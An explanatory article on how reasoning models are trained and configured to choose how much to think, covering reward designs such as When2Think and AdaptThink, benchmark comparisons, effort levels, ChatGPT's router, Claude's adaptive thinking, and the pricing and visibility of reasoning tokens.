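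Even a perfect check of an answer can't show whether more thinking would correct it. Thinking corrected 62 percent of the roughly 3,160 direct answers that Qwen3.5-27B got wrong, so a system with a perfect checker would still have thought about some 1,200 questions without correcting them. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, the models solved between 43 and 73 percent of tasks at their highest effort, so many retries would also fail, and each would cost far more than the attempt before it.

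## How do today's models choose how much to think?

Most everyday questions have no outside checker, so companies can't count on a model retrying after a failed check. During training, they can influence how much a model thinks by rewarding some lengths of reasoning more than others. In the finished product, they can let the model, a separate program or the user set the amount of thinking.

### What a model learns when only the answer counts

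*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek's 2025 model R1. A response earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a reward for using the required format. The reasoning that led to the answer does not affect the reward.

This reward doesn't depend on length. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on how much it writes.

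| Tokens written | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 60% |

On the easy problem, using 5,000 tokens earns the same reward as using 1,000, so training doesn't push the model to stop sooner. Double-checking and trying other methods increase the reward on the hard problem, and the model can do the same on the easy one without losing any reward.

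If the developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens, the best length for the easy problem becomes 1,000 tokens (0.96 − 0.01 = 0.95), while the best length for the hard one is still 5,000 (0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55). The model loses no accuracy. If the penalty rises to 0.15, the best lengths fall to 200 and 1,000 tokens, which lowers accuracy by one point on the easy problem and 40 points on the hard one.

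A per-token penalty can also train a model to give up on problems it can't yet solve. When every attempt at a problem fails, the shortest attempt loses the least reward, so the model learns to stop early, and it can't discover a method that works once it has stopped trying.

Training that rewards only right answers still discourages extremely long reasoning, because developers cap how much a model may write, and a response that hits the cap before reaching an answer gets no reward.

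### Length limits and a learned choice of mode

*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing methods. The simplest treat every question the same way. ThinkPrune caps the length of a response and tightens the cap in rounds, and LASER rewards responses that meet a target length. Other methods set a different target for each question. ShorterBetter, for example, uses the length of the shortest correct answer found so far.

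Three methods from 2025, AdaptThink, Thinkless and ARM, train a model to choose how to respond. In AdaptThink, the model can either reason at length or close its reasoning block immediately and answer directly. A reasoning model almost never answers directly by itself, so training would have almost no direct answers to reward. AdaptThink therefore starts half of the training responses with an empty block and corrects mathematically for the artificial mix. It also adds a small fixed bonus for answering directly, so the model learns to do so when thinking would raise its accuracy by less than the bonus.

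In Thinkless, the model chooses its mode with a single token and may then write thousands more. The training signal about that choice would get lost among the signals about the other tokens, so Thinkless trains the choice separately. ARM offers more than two formats, including a short chain of thought and code, and adjusts the rewards so that training doesn't settle on one format too early.

### The When2Think reward

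A fixed price or bonus takes no account of how hard a problem is. Shim and colleagues scale theirs to the difficulty of each problem:

1. Before training, a reference model attempts each problem 16 times. The researchers record how often it succeeds and its average length in tokens, τ. They multiply the success rate by 0.9 to get α, so a high α means an easy problem.
2. During training, the model writes 16 responses to each problem. As in AdaptThink, half of them start with an empty reasoning block.
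3. Each response earns a reward of V(1 + λδ) − α. V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and δ is a bonus of 0.05.
4. For a direct answer, λ is 1, so a right answer earns the full bonus. For a response of T tokens with reasoning, λ = exp(−Tα/τ), so the bonus shrinks as the response gets longer, and shrinks faster on easier problems.

The table shows this calculation for a problem the reference model always solves (α = 0.9) and one it solves a tenth of the time (α = 0.09).

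| Response | Always solved: bonus kept | Reward | Solved a tenth of the time: bonus kept | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, direct | 100% | 0.150 | 100% | 0.960 |
| Right, thinking for the reference length | 41% | 0.120 | 91% | 0.956 |
| Right, thinking for twice as long | 17% | 0.108 | 84% | 0.952 |
| Wrong | 0% | −0.900 | 0% | −0.090 |

The bonus is tiny compared with the reward for being right. If a model always solves the easy problem when it thinks for the reference length, it earns more on average by answering directly only if its direct answers are right more than 97 percent of the time. On the hard problem, extra length barely changes the reward.

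Subtracting α lowers the reward for every response to a given problem equally, so it doesn't change which response is best. It matters when the training compares rewards across the problems in a batch. Right answers to hard problems and wrong answers to easy ones then count as surprising, and both have a strong effect on the model.

The reward gives the model no reason to give up early on problems that the reference model never solves. For these problems, α is practically zero, so a right answer keeps almost the whole bonus at any length, and a wrong answer gets a reward of about zero whether it took 100 tokens or 16,000. Shim and colleagues found that the model's failed chains of thought often ran on towards the length limit.

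### Does it work?

Shim and colleagues started from a small model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's reasoning. They used about 40,000 competition problems from the DeepScaleR set. The table compares the resulting model with others of the same size. GSM-Plus contains altered school word problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts is right.

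| Model | GSM-Plus solved | Tokens | AIME 2024 solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| ThinkPrune | 81.8% | 609 | 46.0% | 6,236 |
| AdaptThink | 83.6% | 716 | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| Thinkless | 85.8% | 1,799 | 46.7% | 11,023 |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |

When2Think gained 10 points on AIME over its starting model and used 28 percent fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR-Preview, which learned from the same problems by ordinary reinforcement learning, used even fewer tokens and did about as well. Its two-point lead is less than one problem out of 30. So training a model to get right answers doesn't always lengthen its reasoning. DeepScaleR's developers started with a low cap on length and raised it in stages, which may have taught the model to be brief.

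Scaling the reward helps more clearly on easy questions. On MATH-500, whose problems are graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, When2Think reasoned on about 20 percent of the easiest problems and more than 70 percent of the hardest. At level 1 it used 619 tokens, compared with 1,250 for DeepScaleR-Preview, and was slightly more accurate. At level 5 the two used similar numbers of tokens, but DeepScaleR-Preview got 75.8 percent right and When2Think 70.7 percent.

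When2Think's learned choice of whether to reason hardly carried over to subjects other than mathematics. On a test covering 13 subjects, it reasoned on 64 to 70 percent of the mathematics questions, depending on difficulty, but on 97 to 99 percent of the others. It was still more accurate than its starting model and used 8 to 16 percent fewer tokens, mostly because its reasoning was shorter.

A larger model, with 7 billion weights, gained less from the method. When2Think solved 68.7 percent of the AIME 2024 problems with an average of 7,855 tokens, and AdaptThink solved 68.0 percent with 6,682. Shim and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences could come from random variation in training.

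*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty without a reference model, in a system that reasons about images. The system attempts each problem several times and uses its success rate to measure the problem's current difficulty. If most attempts succeed, training favours the shorter of two right answers. If most fail, a right answer earns extra reward for being longer than a wrong one. In between, only the reward for the answer counts. This estimate changes as the model improves, while When2Think's reflects what the reference model could do before training. The researchers report processing 1.7 to 3.6 times as many questions in the same time as systems that call image tools. Much of that gain probably comes from replacing the tools, so it is weak evidence for the effect of the length rule.

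### How a model comes to have effort levels

These methods give a model one policy for how long to think, whereas commercial models usually offer several. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to support low, medium and high effort, according to their model card (2025). All three levels use the same weights, and the user picks one by naming it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation.

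Anthropic's Claude models seem to work similarly. The company's *Steering thinking* mentions that the effort value becomes part of the prompt. A developer could train a model to follow such a setting by using a different penalty per token for each level, with a large penalty at "low". Neither company's document gives the reward used to train its levels.

Alibaba's "Qwen3 Technical Report" (2025) describes training a model on examples with and without reasoning, along with short commands that switch between the two. Users can also limit the number of thinking tokens. When the model reaches the limit, a program inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. The Qwen team reported that the model could answer at that point without specific training.

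When a model acts as an agent, its effort level affects more than how much it thinks. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at a higher level, Claude reads more files, runs more checks and does more work before returning to the user. At a lower level, Claude is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to use tokens finding it.

### ChatGPT's router

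OpenAI made the most prominent attempt to automate this choice for the public when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's announcement, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".

The launch went badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the switching system had been broken for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Within days OpenAI added manual "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes and brought back GPT-4o, an older model that many users missed. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted Altman's prediction that "most users will want Auto", but said that a router doesn't remove complexity and that users have to take over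 when it fails.

The router did get more people to use reasoning. Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of subscribers on the Plus plan from 7 to 24 percent. Over the next year, however, OpenAI withdrew the router step by step:

- In December 2025 it stopped routing users of the Free and Go plans automatically and made the fast model their default, as Wired reported.
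- In March 2026 it moved the automatic option into a settings menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). The Decoder described routing as a long-standing sore spot for OpenAI, because many users had found it opaque.
- In August 2026 it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for the amount of thinking, and announced a "Think" button for Free and Go users.
- On 14 September 2026 it retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record. ChatGPT can still switch models by itself for safety reasons.

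By late November 2026, ChatGPT's slider ran from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Plus subscribers can choose up to High, while more expensive plans include every level. Automatic thinking remains as a setting for ChatGPT Business, where Instant can still use extra thinking without the user asking for it.

OpenAI doesn't say in these notes why it gave up the router. One possible reason, suggested by earlier results, is that the wording of a question is a poor guide to how much thinking will help. Another is that a router has no information about how much a mistake would matter. Someone may ask about a drug dose out of curiosity or because they are about to take the drug, so the same question can need different amounts of thought. The slider lets users take the stakes into account, but they still have to guess whether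 thinking would improve the answer.

In October 2026 OpenAI also made the choice between a quick answer and a slower one less rigid. GPT-6 can start answering while it continues to think or use tools, and then add to its answer.

### Claude's adaptive thinking

Anthropic leaves most of the decision to the model. Developers used to set a limit on Claude's thinking in tokens. In November 2025 Anthropic introduced an effort setting as a trial feature for Claude Opus 4.5, and in 2026 it began replacing the token limits with adaptive thinking, in which Claude judges for each request whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer and how much to do. In one conversation it may answer a factual question immediately and then reason at length about a bug in a program.

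The effort setting is only "soft guidance" on whether Claude thinks before answering. Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and may skip it on them at medium. It almost always thinks at high effort and always does at the two levels above that. Developers can also influence whether it thinks by adding a sentence such as "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message. The only firm limit is a separate cap on total output.

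Developers have less control over thinking in the newest models. In Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, they can't switch adaptive thinking off, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that at medium effort or above, asking the model to answer directly doesn't stop it from thinking. At the highest effort levels, Anthropic has seen it start other agents to review its own work.

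OpenAI similarly lets developers who build software with its models choose among up to seven levels of thinking, from "none" to "max", and within each level the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol no longer accept "none". Google also moved from token limits to named levels in 2025, when Gemini 3 replaced Gemini 2.5's thinking budget with a thinking level.

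This division of labour fits the theory of when computation is worth the time and money. The effort level reflects how much the user minds paying and waiting, and the model estimates how much thinking would help. But the level doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be unless the user raises it for important questions.

### Who pays for a wrong choice?

A ChatGPT subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so when a model thinks for too long, OpenAI pays for most of the extra computation and the user loses time. When the model thinks too little, the user is harmed by any wrong answer that results. A developer who pays by the token pays for the extra thinking and is also harmed by wrong answers, while the AI company earns more when the model writes more. The two pricing methods therefore give companies opposite incentives, although that isn't evidence that any company acts on them.

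Companies also control the cost of thinking through usage limits. When a ChatGPT user reaches a limit on thinking, the service may switch to a different model. Administrators of company accounts have been able to send requests that the automatic mode selected for reasoning to a smaller model that uses no credits. An employee who relied on the automatic mode could then get a weaker reasoning model than it would otherwise have used.

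Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium effort by default, while Fable 5.2 uses high. A developer who switches from Opus to Fable by changing only the model's name still gets working answers, so they may not notice that they are paying for a higher effort level, at twice the price per token.

Anthropic normally stores the earlier part of a conversation so that the model can reuse it cheaply, but changing the effort level makes that copy unusable. At Fable 5.2's prices, rereading 100,000 tokens costs about 2 cents with the stored copy and 80 cents without it. Lowering the effort for one easy question would have to save almost 20,000 tokens of thinking, at $40 per million, to make up the difference. Anthropic earlier advised keeping the level fixed and asking for more or less thinking in the message, but Fable 5.2 often doesn't think less when asked.

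### What users can see

Anthropic and OpenAI charge for every token of a model's reasoning but don't show developers the full text. Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, and OpenAI keeps the text hidden. Developers can see how many tokens the model used. In one of Anthropic's sample records, 312 of the 348 billed output tokens are thinking, so about nine tenths of the output charge is for text the customer can't read in full.

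If thinking uses up the whole allowance of output tokens, the customer can pay and get no answer. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer combined when they start using its reasoning models.

Chat app users see less. After the GPT-5 launch, ChatGPT users could hover over a button to find out which model the router had chosen, but this didn't show whether the other model would have done better.

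### Was the choice right?

OpenAI said in 2025 that it trained its router on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. The first two signals can miss the errors that matter most, because someone who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to switch. Similarly, people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem rarely notice their mistake.

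There is little public evidence for adaptive thinking. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells access to Claude, and its guide *Adaptive thinking* says that the method "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed limit on thinking, but gives no figures. Anthropic advises customers to test a sample of their own requests with and without an instruction to think less, then compare how often the model thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are. OpenAI similarly tells developers to use its second-highest level only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

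Such tests can show which level suits a company's work on average. To find out whether the model chose well on a particular question, a researcher must run it both with and without thinking, as the studies of open models did. That isn't possible with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because neither lets users turn thinking off completely. Researchers can still compare low effort with high, but the model may still choose to think at low effort.
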